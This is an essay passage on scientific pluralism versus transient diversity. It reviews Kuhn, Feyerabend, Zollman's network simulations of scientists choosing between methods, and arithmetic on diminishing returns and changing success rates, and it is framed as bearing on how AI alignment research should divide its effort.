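# Transient diversity and permanent pluralism in science, and which of them fits AI alignment research

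## What the two sides disagree about

Scientific pluralism is the view that a field benefits from having several approaches to its subject at once, or cannot avoid having them, and that one approach need not eventually replace the others. Monism is the opposing view that science should aim at one complete and correct account of each subject. Both are views about plurality, the fact that several approaches coexist. For example, nuclear physicists work with several models of the atomic nucleus, and climate scientists run many different simulations of the climate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Pluralism* (2021) notes that behavioural biologists often have more than one explanation for the same behaviour.

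Few philosophers of science now object to a diversity of approaches, but they disagree about whether it should end. Kevin Zollman, a philosopher who builds computer models of scientific communities, values diversity as a stage on the way to well-founded agreement on which theory or method is best. Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science at Cambridge, and Helen Longino, a philosopher who has studied the sciences of human behaviour, hold that some fields should keep several approaches indefinitely. AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend, or what is good (people disagree about which). The question of whether diversity should end arises there because research agendas differ in how they define the problem as well as in how they try to solve it.

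### Kuhn's argument for disagreement

Much of this literature starts from an argument in *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice* (1977) by Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science. Kuhn asked what would happen if scientists had what many philosophers had been looking for, a single rule that picked the best theory from the current evidence. Scientists with the same evidence would all make the same choice at the same time. But a new theory has few successes because nobody has had time to develop it, while the old one has decades of work behind it. If the rule favoured the old theory, nobody would take up the new one and find out what it could do. If it favoured the new theory, everyone would drop the old one before anybody had defended it seriously. Either way, the field would lose something Kuhn thought fields in fact have, a period of years in which some scientists work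 on the new theory and others on the old one. To have such a period, scientists need a way of deciding that lets reasonable people disagree.

The argument assumes that scientists learn how good an approach is mainly by working on it. If the relevant results appeared regardless of who worked on what, a field would lose nothing by agreeing completely while it waited for them.

Kuhn's best example is astronomy. Copernicus's sun-centred system was no more accurate than Ptolemy's earth-centred one until Kepler drastically revised it, more than sixty years after Copernicus's death. Kepler had taken it up for reasons other than accuracy. Kuhn remarks that without such reasons nobody would have improved the system, and astronomers might have forgotten Copernicus.

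Kuhn argues that Kepler and his opponents could both be reasonable because scientists can share standards and still choose different theories. He lists five standards: accuracy, consistency (with itself and with other accepted theories), scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. These are imprecise, and they can conflict. Consistency favoured a stationary earth, since the physics of the day relied on one to explain how stones fall and water pumps work. Simplicity favoured Copernicus if one counted the circles needed for the rough features of planetary motion (one per planet against Ptolemy's two), but not if one counted the work of calculating where a planet would be on a given night, which was about the same in both systems.

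Later writers explain the source of diversity differently. Philip Kitcher and Michael Strevens argued that scientists with identical standards will still divide their labour if the rewards are right, because someone who wants credit has a reason to join the less crowded approach. Paul Thagard pointed to unequal access to information. The case for diversity holds whichever explanation is correct, and it does not require any deep view about science. Muszynski and Malaterre (2020), in *A roadmap to explanatory pluralism*, describe the most practical form of this case as a hedge against a policy of funding only the research currently thought to be the right way to make discoveries.

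The two sides also disagree about how many serious alternatives there are to protect. David Hull, reviewing the 2006 collection *Scientific Pluralism*, wrote that respectable alternatives were very hard to find in the two areas he knew well enough to judge, evolutionary theory and the classification of organisms. One contributor had noted that biologists since Darwin had proposed over twenty explanations of sex, and she investigated three. Hull expected science to slow down appreciably if philosophers talked scientists into pluralism, and he thought that a field already full of respectable theories might need a bit of monism. But he also thought diversity deserved more than the mere tolerance that one contributor asked of scientists. He advised suiting the policy to the state of the field.

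### Feyerabend's stronger claim

The Austrian philosopher Paul Feyerabend, who overlapped with Kuhn at Berkeley around 1960, thought Kuhn allowed far too little diversity in science. He read a draft of *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* and disliked its account of "normal science", the long periods in which a field works within one framework, or paradigm, and leaves alternatives alone. *Feyerabend and Kuhn on Monism and Pluralism* (Chang, 2024) examines the very long letters he wrote to Kuhn about this. One of his central arguments was that many tests of a theory become possible only when somebody has developed an alternative to it. His example was Brownian motion, the jitter of tiny particles in a fluid. He claimed that the old thermodynamics, which dealt with heat without reference to molecules, would not by itself have revealed that this motion was a problem for it. In his account,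 physicists found the problem by working out the rival kinetic theory, which treats heat as the motion of molecules, and testing its predictions. Chang allows that the history could be disputed but finds the general point plausible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Feyerabend* calls the resulting position "theoretical pluralism", the view that scientists should construct and defend as many alternative theories as possible, to have the best chance of refuting the ones they already hold.

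This changes how long a field needs rival theories. Kuhn's argument implies that scientists need them while the choice is open, and that this particular reason for disagreeing ends once they have thoroughly tested the new theory. Feyerabend's argument makes that reason permanent, because the winning theory needs testing as much as any other and some of the best tests come from its competitors. He wrote in 1965 that the plurality of theories is not "a preliminary stage of knowledge" which the "one true theory" will some day replace.

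Zollman quotes that sentence and regards Feyerabend as perhaps the most extreme champion of diversity, but he adds that even in his papers of those years Feyerabend does not advocate holding on to inferior theories indefinitely. This is consistent with the sentence, because a field can always contain several theories and still drop each of them in turn. The letters complicate this a little, since Feyerabend also told Kuhn that a defeated theory may stay in use, as classical mechanics does when astronomers calculate the movements of the outer planets. But a theory can stay in use without still competing with the theory that defeated it, so a defense of using it is not yet a defense of keeping it as a rival.

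### Beliefs, effort and aims

People who praise diversity in science may mean that scientists believe different things, work on different things, or want different things. These people often switch between the three meanings without noticing.

Diversity of belief exists when members of a field disagree about which theory is true or which method works best. Diversity of effort exists when they spend their time and money on different approaches. Either can exist without the other. The head of a laboratory may give an idea one chance in five and still assign a student to it because nobody else is working on it. A whole field may agree that one treatment is the best bet and still fund work on two others. Researchers who disagree in private may all work on whatever wins grants. Kuhn's argument shows only that diversity of effort is useful. He thought that scientists had to disagree in order to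 divide their work, but Kitcher and Strevens deny this. Zollman's simulated scientists always use the method they currently think best, so they stop exploring once they agree.

Diversity of aims exists when members of a field want different things from their research, or count different results as success. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of climate modelling, where some simulations are used to predict global averages and others to work out regional change. The modellers can agree on every fact about the climate and still have different aims, so evidence alone does little to reduce this kind of diversity, though it tends to reduce diversity of belief. People who say that diversity should end once the tests are in are therefore talking about diversity of belief, and of effort insofar as it follows belief.

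It is sometimes hard to say which kind of disagreement scientists are having. Astronomers who weigh simplicity against consistency differently may disagree about the planets, or about what they want from a theory of the planets.

### What "permanent" can mean

The word "permanent" is just as loose. It can be a prediction that a plurality will last. Some philosophers, including Longino, predict this because they think the world is too complex, or too lacking in order, for one account to cover. Others predict it because researchers' interests diverge and will continue to. In climate science and cosmology the reason is more mundane. Each simulation reflects how its makers built it up over the years, and the differences persist. None of these reasons shows that the plurality is good, so a monist could accept them all and still regret it.

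It can also express a recommendation that a plurality should last, whether or not it would last by itself. Chang takes this position when he asks scientists to cultivate several systems of practice in the same field. Anyone who calls for this presumably doubts that the systems would all survive without help, so the recommendation may apply in exactly the cases where the prediction is false.

The weakest pluralist claim is that nobody should set an end date for supporting several approaches in advance. A funder can back three approaches with no closing date and still expect to close two of them when the results come in. Some pluralists stay near this claim. The philosopher Stéphanie Ruphy, for instance, urges her colleagues to make arguments about particular settings and times, and to set aside whether the world is disunified. In *Scientific Pluralism*, Longino and her co-editors defend a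 related thesis, quoted by Hull, that one can tell whether a part of the world needs several accounts only by examining the results of research on it. If they are right, nobody can set an end date beforehand or rule one out.

Zollman could accept the weakest claim without changing his view. He wants diversity to last long enough for scientists to test the options, and scientists who are still doing the work do not know how long that is. He cannot accept the recommendation, at least for the kind of problem he models, because a community that never agrees on such a problem has failed. I think Feyerabend's 1965 sentence is most naturally read as a recommendation that includes a prediction, although, as Zollman noticed, it recommends less than it appears to.

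### Competitive and compatible pluralism

Whether a field should expect its diversity of approaches to end depends on whether those approaches are rival or complementary. Rival approaches address the same question, and at most one of them is needed or can be right. Complementary approaches answer different questions, or each supply something the others lack. The philosopher of science Sandra Mitchell draws a similar distinction between competitive and compatible pluralism. Under competitive pluralism, a field keeps several lines of research open only until its members can tell which one is right. Under compatible pluralism, it keeps several explanations permanently, because the thing they explain has many levels and many causes. For example, social and molecular epidemiologists both explain why some groups of people are less healthy than others, and anyone who thinks one kind of explanation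 should replace the other has to argue for it.

*The landscape of integrative pluralism* (Mitchell, 2023) discusses how a protein folds into its functional shape. Physicists model folding by the thermodynamic properties of the different structures and treat the surrounding water as uniform. Chemists describe the water more realistically but leave out the other molecules in the cell. Biologists include those molecules because some of them affect folding. Since each model leaves out something that another includes, none translates neatly into the others, and there would be no point in making them compete.

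Compatible pluralism still limits which theories scientists can accept together. Mitchell assumes that there is one world, and that the accounts scientists accept of its different features must not contradict each other. The *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* article on her *Biological Complexity and Integrative Pluralism* reports that she rejects retaining all the theories that emerge, inconsistent ones included. Longino is more permissive here, since she allows that incompatible explanations of the same behaviour may both have to be kept.

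Jeroen Van Bouwel, a philosopher at Ghent, has a finer classification, in which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts six types. Anything-goes pluralism accepts every explanation. Isolationist pluralism allows explanations at different levels to stand without contact. Interactive pluralism encourages contact between them but does not require combining them, while integrative pluralism combines them where possible. Temporary pluralism keeps several explanations only until one proves right. Explanatory reductionism, which looks for a single basic level of explanation, is not really a form of pluralism, and Van Bouwel's *Plans of pluralism* lists just the other five. The modellers hold temporary pluralism, which he also calls moderate.

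## Why Zollman's model wants diversity to end

The best-known argument for temporary pluralism is a computer simulation that Zollman published in 2010, in which groups of scientists do better when they disagree for a while but worse when they disagree for too long. He adapted the design from the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal's work on how people learn from their neighbours, and introduced it with a story from medicine.

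### The ulcer story

For decades doctors attributed peptic ulcers, which are sores in the lining of the stomach or the first part of the gut, to either stomach acid or bacteria. Two bacteriologists proposed the bacterial explanation in 1875, and before 1900 several researchers reported spiral organisms in the stomachs of people or animals. The acid explanation gained support after 1915, when doctors first used antacids to relieve the symptoms. In 1954 Eddy Palmer, a prominent American gastroenterologist, published a study of stomach biopsies from more than 1,000 patients. He found no bacteria living in any of them and concluded that earlier researchers' samples had been contaminated. According to Zollman, most researchers then abandoned the bacterial explanation. A Greek doctor, John Lykoudis, treated ulcers with antibiotics from 1958, by all reports very successfully, but he could not publish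 his results and the authorities eventually fined him.

As far as anyone can tell, Palmer had made an honest mistake. He used a stain that shows *Helicobacter pylori* poorly. A silver stain would have shown it, but pathologists used that mainly on nerve tissue. In 1979 Robin Warren saw the bacterium in a human stomach. He and Barry Marshall had so much trouble persuading their colleagues that Marshall drank a solution of it, fell ill and cured himself with antibiotics. They won a Nobel Prize in 2005 for showing that the bacterium is the main cause of ulcers.

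Zollman thinks each researcher behaved sensibly, given Palmer's study, but that the field still wasted thirty years. If fewer people had read or believed the study, some researchers would have kept looking for bacteria. But he does not wish the field were still divided, because further effort to refute the bacterial explanation would now be wasted.

This story is historically doubtful, because most researchers had apparently dropped the bacterial explanation of ulcers before Palmer published his study. Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, searched English-language papers on the causes of ulcers from 1943 to 1953, just before Palmer's study. Of the 162 papers they analysed, only four mention bacteria as a possible cause, and only one of those in any detail. The string "acid" occurs in 145. Earlier bacteriologists had blamed the wrong microbes,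 and others could not reproduce their results. Many doctors had also moved to explanations that combined acid with stress, personality or heredity, so they were not choosing between two options.

The sample covers one language and one database, but four papers in 162 is very few. Radomski and colleagues conclude that the case cannot illustrate the harm of spreading results too widely, and they doubt that philosophers will easily find another that does. They also find it implausible that a whole field would read a flawed study and miss the flaw. Palmer even cited a paper that had warned against his staining method. Zollman's simulated scientists never criticise each other's work, so wide circulation can spread a misleading result but cannot expose it.

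Part of the story still holds. In *Heuristic Reevaluation of the Bacterial Hypothesis of Peptic Ulcer Disease*, Šešelja and Straßer relate the usual history, in which neither explanation was decisively confirmed or refuted before 1954, and argue that the bacterial one still deserved work in the 1950s. If they are right, the field did stop collecting evidence on the better option for decades. The failed replications also resemble the simulation, where scientists have bad luck with a good method early on and drop it. But we lack evidence that one widely read study caused researchers to drop the bacterial explanation.

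### Building the model

Zollman treats the choice of method as a bandit problem, a repeated choice between options whose success rates can be learned only by trying them. The name comes from slot machines. A gambler with two machines wants to find out which pays better, but every coin spent finding out may go into the worse one. Similarly, an ulcer researcher who works on acid learns how well that approach works but nothing about bacteria.

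The simulation has two methods, with success rates of 0.5 and 0.499. In each round, each scientist picks a method, applies it 1,000 times and counts the successes. The rates stay fixed, and one success does not make the next more or less likely. Zollman accepted that real theories can run out of applications or open up new ones, but left such cases for later work.

Each scientist starts with an opinion about each method. Zollman represents it by a beta distribution, a curve showing how likely the scientist thinks each success rate between 0 and 1 is. Two numbers, α and β, set the curve's shape and can be thought of as successes and failures she imagines having already seen. Her best estimate of the rate is α/(α + β). If she then sees s successes in n tries, she adds the successes to α and the failures to β, and her estimate becomes (α + s)/(α + β + n). As she sees more results, her starting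 numbers matter less and her estimate approaches the true rate. Zollman drew the starting numbers at random from between 0 and 4, so the first 1,000 results easily outweigh them.

Each scientist in the network sees her own results and those of the colleagues she is linked to, and gives both the same weight. In the next round she uses whichever method has the higher estimate, and she never tries the other one just to learn about it. Zollman calls this behaviour myopic and thinks it realistic, because tenure, grants and awards go to people with current successes. He also points out that a scientist who can read her colleagues' results would prefer to leave the exploring to them, and if everyone does that, nobody explores. After 10,000 rounds he checks whether every scientist is using the better method.

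### How a group locks in

Zollman's example of lock-in needs only one scientist. She believes that method 1 succeeds 25% of the time and method 2 succeeds 75% of the time. She is right about method 2, but method 1 actually succeeds 80% of the time. She uses method 2, and it succeeds about as often as she expected, so she never tries method 1 and never discovers her mistake. If she had overestimated method 1 instead, she would have tried it and corrected her estimate. In this kind of problem, the mistakes that last are underestimates of methods that nobody is using.

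A whole group of scientists can settle on the worse method. If two methods succeed at rates of 0.5 and 0.499, a scientist should expect 500 successes in 1,000 trials from the better one and 499 from the worse one, but chance typically moves each count up or down by about 16. The better method will therefore look worse in almost half of all single comparisons. The group would need about 500 batches of 1,000 trials on each method before the typical error in the comparison shrank to the size of the difference. If everyone sees everyone's results, they all have nearly the same evidence after the first round, and they soon all move to whichever method has done better by chance. After that, nobody collects results on the other method, and they go back to it only if the one they are using does badly enough.

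Zollman compared three kinds of network. In a cycle, each scientist sees the results of two neighbours. In a wheel, one scientist in the middle also exchanges results with everyone. In a complete network, everyone sees everyone's results. The cycles agreed on the better method most often and the complete networks least often. He then simulated every possible network of up to six scientists and found that groups with more links did worse on average. In a cycle, an unlucky run of results for the better method reaches only a few people, and the others keep using that method long enough to show that it is better. But cycles take longer to agree, and Zollman describes this as a trade-off between speed and accuracy.

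### Stubborn scientists

Diversity also lasts longer if the scientists are hard to persuade. In the model, a stubborn scientist has large starting values of α and β. Zollman's example has three scientists who hold the same initial estimate with different degrees of firmness. After they all see 8 successes in 12 tries, their estimates move to 0.6, 0.56 and 0.52. A scientist who starts with α and β both equal to 4 ends up at 12/20, or 0.6, while one who starts with both equal to 44 ends up at 52/100, or 0.52. Someone with no prior opinion would estimate two thirds.

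Zollman tested how stubbornness affects networks of seven scientists by raising the upper limit on their starting numbers from 4 into the thousands. Little changed up to a limit of 1,000, and the cycle was still best. At about 3,000 the three networks did almost equally well, and at higher limits the order reversed, with the complete network best by far. Its members were too stubborn to abandon a method after a few bad rounds, but they saw enough results to change their minds eventually. Members of a cycle were just as stubborn, but each saw the results of only three scientists, including herself, and many of these groups had still not agreed after 10,000 rounds.

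Limited information and stubbornness each protect a group from hasty agreement, but a group that has both may not agree at all. Zollman says that if the ulcer researchers had been both uninformed and dogmatic, they might still be arguing today. He therefore values diversity only as a stage on the way to agreement.

Zollman also notes that at the middle setting, a limit of about 3,000, it hardly matters how the scientists in a group are connected. These groups do slightly worse than a cycle of open-minded scientists or a complete network of very stubborn ones, but the setting might suit a field whose members do not know how widely their results circulate.

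### What counts as failure

The case against too much diversity depends partly on how Zollman defines success. A run succeeds only if every scientist is using the better method at the end. He argues that 10,000 rounds is already extreme, so a group that has not agreed by then has failed.

This scoring gives the same result to groups in very different positions. Suppose all seven scientists in one group have settled on the worse method, while in another group six use the better method and one still uses the worse one. Both groups count as failures, but the first loses seven times as many successes per round and has stopped collecting the evidence that would correct it. The second still gets results on both methods. Scoring the groups by their total successes, or by whether they could still discover a mistake, would favor the second. In a later model with Erich Kummerfeld, Zollman used the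 average payoff over all rounds.

A different score would probably not reverse his conclusion, because the holdout would still be wasting her effort, but it would make lingering disagreement look much less bad than agreement on the wrong method. Diversity has to end mainly because the model assumes that one method has a higher success rate for everyone and that the rates never change. Once the scientists know which method that is, they have no reason to use the other. Zollman assumed this from the start, and learned from the simulations how long the group should take to settle on the better method.

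He also writes that groups with both limited information and extreme opinions maintain their diversity indefinitely. Strictly speaking, that cannot happen in his model. If a connected group keeps using both methods, then in every round some pair of neighbours are using different ones, and those two see results on both. If this went on forever, some pair would learn both success rates to any precision and would choose the same method. "Indefinitely" can only mean longer than 10,000 rounds. In the very long run every group agrees, rightly or wrongly, so the model cannot represent a field that keeps two approaches permanently.

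### When sparse networks help

Many readers took Zollman to be advising scientists to communicate less. Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner (2016), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, tested how far that advice holds. They mostly used Zollman's simpler 2007 model, in which scientists know the success rate of one method and must find out whether the other is slightly better or slightly worse. They compared cycles with complete networks, running each setting at least 10,000 times.

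The cycle's advantage was fragile. With six scientists and 1,000 applications per round, it fell to about two percentage points when the better method's success rate was raised from 0.501 to 0.51, and it had effectively vanished at 0.53. It also shrank in larger groups. With 100 scientists and a success rate of 0.501, the cycles found the better method in every run and the complete networks in 99.12% of runs, but the cycles took 1,977 rounds on average and the complete networks took 20.

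Sparse networks help when learning is hard, which happens when the methods are nearly equal, the group is small or each round produces little data. When the methods are nearly equal, choosing the wrong one also does little harm. A group that settles on the worse method in Zollman's model loses one success in every 500. That may matter for a drug that millions of people take, but it hardly matters for most choices between research methods.

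Rosenstock and colleagues add that a community cannot tell which situation it is in, because it is still trying to find out how much better one option is than the other. They also think that limiting communication is an odd remedy for a shortage of data, and would rather see larger studies, more researchers, or scientists who sometimes test a method they do not currently favour. Kummerfeld and Zollman had already simulated scientists of this last kind, who try the apparently worse option with a small fixed probability. Cycles did better than complete networks when the scientists explored rarely, but complete networks did better when they explored more, because the scientists then kept testing both options even when they knew each other's results.

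None of this counts against transient diversity itself. Rosenstock and colleagues regard its value as one of the few results that hold up across different models, and one that real communities can take seriously. But they say that groups with easy problems may need little or none.

### What diversity costs

Jingyi Wu and Cailin O'Connor reviewed these models in 2023 and gave as much attention to the harms of diversity as to its benefits. The most obvious harm is wasted effort. Scientists who test an option that turns out to be worse use money and time that others could have spent on the better one, and in medicine they may be giving patients a worse treatment. Diversity also delays agreement. Almost everything that makes simulated groups more likely to agree on the right answer also makes them slower to agree.

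Another harm is that a temporary disagreement can become permanent. In one model that Wu and O'Connor discuss, scientists pay more attention to evidence that fits what they already believe. A mild bias helps the group by keeping its members from dropping options too soon, but a strong one splits it into camps that ignore each other's evidence. In another model, by Wu, a dominant group ignores a marginalised group's results. The marginalised scientists learn from everyone and tend to end up with true beliefs, while the dominant group sticks with the worse theory in some runs. Outsiders can also exploit a lasting disagreement. Tobacco companies, for example, paid for research on asbestos to create doubt about whether smoking was a main cause of lung disease.

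Wu and O'Connor compare these mechanisms with the strategy of a well-informed gambler, who would mostly play the machine that looks best and occasionally try the others, perhaps less often over time. Stubbornness, secrecy and distrust all lead to some exploration, but none leads to the right amount. Wu and O'Connor therefore prefer to have funding bodies give most of their money to the most promising approaches and smaller sums to the rest, since this doesn't require scientists to disagree. Some of the gambler's strategies keep testing the other machines at a low rate forever, so even in a bandit problem a sensible community might always spend a little on options it thinks are worse.

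They oppose limiting communication as a general policy but allow that it can be useful for a short time. The Event Horizon Telescope project, which produced images of a black hole, had four teams work separately with different methods before comparing their results. Because the teams had not influenced each other, their agreement was better evidence that the images were right.

Wu and O'Connor also point to a weakness in the comparison with the gambler. A gambler can see whether she has won, but scientists often disagree about what a result shows and about which approach is most promising. A funder may therefore not know which approach to fund most.

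### The same pattern in other models

Zollman's conclusion extends beyond slot-machine models. Smaldino and colleagues (2024), in *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving*, reviewed six families of models from economics, biology, psychology and philosophy. They claim that anything that makes a group's diversity of solutions last longer will improve the solution the group finally agrees on.

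One family consists of landscape models, in which a solution is a list of yes-or-no choices and the value of each choice depends on some of the others. Modellers picture the solutions as points on a landscape where height stands for quality. An agent who changes one choice at a time and keeps only the improvements may get stuck on a low hill when there is a much higher one elsewhere. Agents also copy each other. In *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (2026), for instance, an agent sometimes adopts the choices of its most successful neighbour if that improves its own result. If all agents can copy the best solution at once, they may all end up on the same low hill. David Lazer and Allan Friedman found in 2007 that groups with many links did best on simple landscapes and groups with few links on rugged ones. In a more recent landscape model, groups found better solutions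 when their members made copying mistakes, even when they got up to half of the choices wrong.

The claim that Smaldino and colleagues make is about the solution on which a group finally agrees. A group that never agrees has no final solution to judge, so the principle does not apply to it. They acknowledge that diversity can last too long, and that several ways of prolonging it may work badly together, as in Zollman's stubborn cycles. They also list four assumptions that the models share:

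- The problem is well specified, so that people can compare solutions directly.
- It is too hard for individuals to solve alone.
- Everyone wants the best solution they know of, and they agree on how good each one is.
- The members of the group have the same goals and share what they know.

Someone who denies that approaches to a subject can be ranked on one scale rejects the first and third assumptions. The six families share these assumptions, so their agreement is not evidence that the assumptions are true.

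Experiments with people give mixed support for limiting communication. In a 2008 study by Winter Mason and colleagues, fully connected groups did best on a problem with a single solution, and groups with fewer links did best on a more complex one. But in a larger study four years later, Mason and Duncan Watts found that fully connected groups did best on complex problems too. Unlike the agents in most models, their participants kept trying different things even though they could see each other's results. Jesse Shore and colleagues later found that people notice what their neighbours are trying and avoid repeating it. These later results weaken the case for limiting communication but not the case for diversity, since the connected groups were still diverse.

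Zollman's warning about agreeing too early, like Kuhn's argument, depends on scientists learning about an approach mainly by working on it. In *Why Models of Scientific Communication Disagree* (2025), Assaad simulated groups of ten agents who shared their evidence, averaged their beliefs or only told each other what they believed, and compared them with agents who did not communicate. Agents who shared evidence or averaged beliefs generally did better than those who worked alone, while agents who only announced their beliefs generally did worse. The benefit of sharing evidence does not contradict Zollman, because Assaad's agents each receive a new piece of evidence in every round whatever they believe. They therefore keep learning about the option they reject and cannot lock in.

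Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin (2026), in *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?*, changed the agents instead. Zollman's scientists estimate how well each method works, whereas each of these agents considers two rival theories of burning. In one theory, burning releases a substance called phlogiston, and in the other, it takes up oxygen. Each agent has predictions under both theories and a separate degree of confidence in each. In one simulation, half of the agents observed how much gas a burning material took up and the other half observed how its mass changed. When agents shared only what each theory predicted, the two halves came to favour different theories, even though they were in contact throughout. When they also shared how confident they were in each theory, both halves came to favour the oxygen theory.

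Here too, the agents receive evidence whichever theory they favour, and both theories stay available to the end. Hallgren and colleagues acknowledge that their comparisons do not test whether keeping a theory that is currently out of favour helps, and they suggest letting the agents choose their own experiments in future work.

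## When diversity should last even in a model

In Zollman's model, scientists should stop using the worse method because they have nothing more to gain from it. This follows from four assumptions about payoffs, meaning what a field gets for its effort. Zollman assumes that everyone measures success on one scale and that each method's success rate never changes. He also assumes that a method works equally well however many scientists use it and however often they have used it, and that scientists gain nothing by combining results from the two methods.

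Other modellers have changed Zollman's assumptions, but mostly to find out how much scientists should communicate. *Robustness and Idealizations in Agent-Based Models of Scientific Interaction*, for instance, describes a version of his simulation with different assumptions about how theories succeed, how scientists interact and how they choose what to work on, where the effect of connections on a group's efficiency depends heavily on the context. Whether the group should end up using a single method is a separate question. The answer depends on the payoffs, as simple arithmetic with invented numbers can show.

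### A fixed gap

Suppose a field has 100 researchers who each make one trial a month. Method 1 succeeds 60% of the time, method 2 succeeds 50% of the time, and neither rate ever changes. If everyone uses method 1, the field averages 60 successes a month. If ten researchers stay with method 2, it averages 59, which adds up to 120 fewer successes over ten years.

The field has to give up some successes to find out which method is better. After about 200 trials of each, the gap of 0.1 is twice the typical error in the comparison. Those 200 trials of method 2 produce 20 fewer successes on average than method 1 would, a small loss for a field that will make 12,000 trials in ten years. But once the researchers know the rates, they learn nothing useful from another trial of method 2. Zollman is right that diversity should end in this case, and the only difficulty is knowing when to end it.

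### Diminishing returns

In most research, the hundredth person to join an approach adds less than the tenth did, because latecomers repeat other people's work or get the applications nobody else wanted. Suppose that *a* researchers using method 1 produce 0.6√*a* and *b* researchers using method 2 produce 0.5√*b*. Because of the square roots, four times as many people using a method produce only twice as much. Method 1 is still better, since the same number of people produce 20% more with it than with method 2.

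If all 100 researchers use method 1, they produce 6.0. Moving one of them to method 2 loses about 0.03 from method 1 and gains 0.5 from method 2. The field should keep moving people until one more would add the same amount to either method. With *a* people on method 1 and *b* on method 2, the next person adds about 0.3/√*a* to method 1 or 0.25/√*b* to method 2. These are equal when *a*/*b* is 1.44, which puts about 59 people on method 1 and 41 on method 2. The field then produces 7.81, 30% more than with everyone on the better method. An even split does almost as well, producing 7.78.

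The researchers in this field know exactly how well each method works and agree that method 1 is better, but they should still divide their effort, and more evidence would not change this. They may not need anyone to organise the split. If the people using a method share its output equally, each gets about 0.078 at the best split, whichever method they use, so nobody gains by switching. This happens because of the square root, and other curves would leave some gap between what is best for the individual and what is best for the field.

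Zollman left out a related case, in which a theory runs out of applications. He thought a constant success rate was still a fair approximation if the number of applications was very large, or if each success opened up about as many new applications as it used up. When neither is true, the field may begin with agreement and become diverse later, the reverse of the order in his simulation. If scientists take the easiest applications of method 1 first, its success rate falls. They should all use it until the rate has fallen from 0.6 to 0.5, then use both methods in proportions that keep the two rates equal.

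Philosophers had discussed diminishing returns long before Zollman's simulation. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) imagined chemists who want to know the structure of a very important molecule and can either study X-ray photographs or build models by guesswork. If *n* chemists use a method, they find the structure with probability *p*(1 − e^(−*kn*)), where *p* is the chance of success with unlimited workers and *k* measures how quickly extra workers bring the method close to that limit. Kitcher assumed that at most one method would work. With *N* chemists in all, the field should divide if ln *p*₁ − ln *p*₂ is less than *kN*. The case for dividing is therefore stronger when there are many chemists, when extra workers quickly bring a method close to its limit, or when the methods have similar prospects. With limits of 0.5 and 0.4 and a *k* of 0.05, four chemists should all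 use the better method, but a hundred should put about 52 people on it. Dividing this way gives the hundred an 83% chance of finding the structure, compared with 50% if they all used the better method.

Kitcher also considered methods that achieve little until a critical mass of people adopt them. If realising the full prospects of even one method would take the whole field or more, everyone should work on the better one. So a small field may have good reason to concentrate on one method where a large field should divide.

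The chemists' search ends when either method gives them the structure, because it only needs to be discovered once. Until then, they should stay divided between the methods even if they know that one is better. Diminishing returns can therefore justify dividing a field while a question is open, but they justify dividing it permanently only if each new success is still valuable after the earlier ones.

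### Success rates that change

A field that has tested both methods thoroughly and chosen the right one can still become wrong if their success rates change. Suppose that all 100 researchers have settled on method 1, which has a rate of 0.6, and the rate of method 2 then rises from 0.5 to 0.7, perhaps because someone in another field has invented an instrument that makes it more practical. If nobody is using method 2, nobody notices, and the field loses an average of 0.1 successes per trial, or ten a month. To detect the change, the field could have kept a tenth of its trials on method 2, which would have lost it an average of 0.01 successes per trial, or one a month, before the change.

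Whether this insurance is worth having depends on how often success rates change and how long the changes last. With ten trials a month, the field would need about ten months to be fairly sure that method 2 had overtaken method 1, and it would lose nine successes in each of those months. If the change came after ten years, the field would already have lost 120 successes to the insurance and would lose another 90 during the delay. The insurance would make up for these losses if the new rate lasted more than 21 months. If the rates never changed, the insurance would be wasted, as it was in the field with a fixed gap.

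The field needs to run extra tests only on the method it has stopped using. If the rate of method 1 fell to 0.4, the researchers would see this in their own results. But they would not see an improvement in a method they don't use, so a correct estimate of its rate can become too low without anyone making a mistake. In Zollman's model, scientists can make lock-in as unlikely as they like by testing both methods for long enough before they agree. If the rates can change, no fixed period of testing will do this.

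Mathematicians call such problems non-stationary bandits. They judge a policy by its regret, which is how many fewer successes it gets than someone who always knew the best option. If the rates are fixed, a good policy's regret grows only as the logarithm of the number of trials, *T*, because it tries the worse option more and more rarely. *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* (2008) proves that any policy that does this well with fixed rates will have a regret of at least the order of *T*/log *T* if the rates can change abruptly. For a million trials, leaving out constants, log *T* is about 14 and *T*/log *T* is about 72,000. The regret is so much larger because someone who has almost stopped trying an option will take a very long time to notice that it has improved.

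Better policies for these problems give less weight to old results. *Incentivized Exploration of Non-Stationary Stochastic Bandits* (2024) describes two of them. A gambler who uses a sliding window counts only recent results, while one who uses discounting gives each result less weight as it gets older. Both add a bonus for uncertainty to each option's average and choose the option with the highest total. If results lose 1% of their weight every round, 1,000 trials from 500 rounds ago count as only about seven. The bonus for a neglected option therefore grows until the gambler tries it again, and this keeps happening for as long as the gambler plays. Wei and Srivastava (2021), in *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits*, showed that if there is a limit on how much the rates can change in total, sliding windows, discounting and periodically starting again from nothing all do about as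 well in the worst case as any policy can. But when nothing has changed, a gambler using these policies throws away good evidence.

In a community, it also matters who tries new options. *Optimal Learning Dynamics of Multi Agents in Restless Multiarmed Bandit Game* (2020) models agents in a changing environment who can look for a good option themselves or copy one from others. Copying always fails if no agent knows a good option. So if a change makes everyone's knowledge out of date, a community that only copies will never recover.

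This is an argument for a small permanent minority. A tenth of the effort, or less, may be enough to notice that a neglected method has improved, and the field doesn't need several approaches of similar size. The exception is a method that improves only when people work on it. A few people who keep trying such a method in its present form may see no change for decades, and the field would have to develop it to learn what it could do.

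### Two parts that the field needs

Diversity can also be worth keeping when different approaches produce different parts of a single result. Suppose a problem has two parts and a field of 100 people gets nothing unless it solves both. If *n* people work on a part, they solve it with probability 1 − e^(−*n*/50). With an even split, the field has a 63% chance of solving each part, so its chance of solving both is 0.63 × 0.63, or about 40%. If everyone works on the same part, they have an 86% chance of solving it but no chance of solving both.

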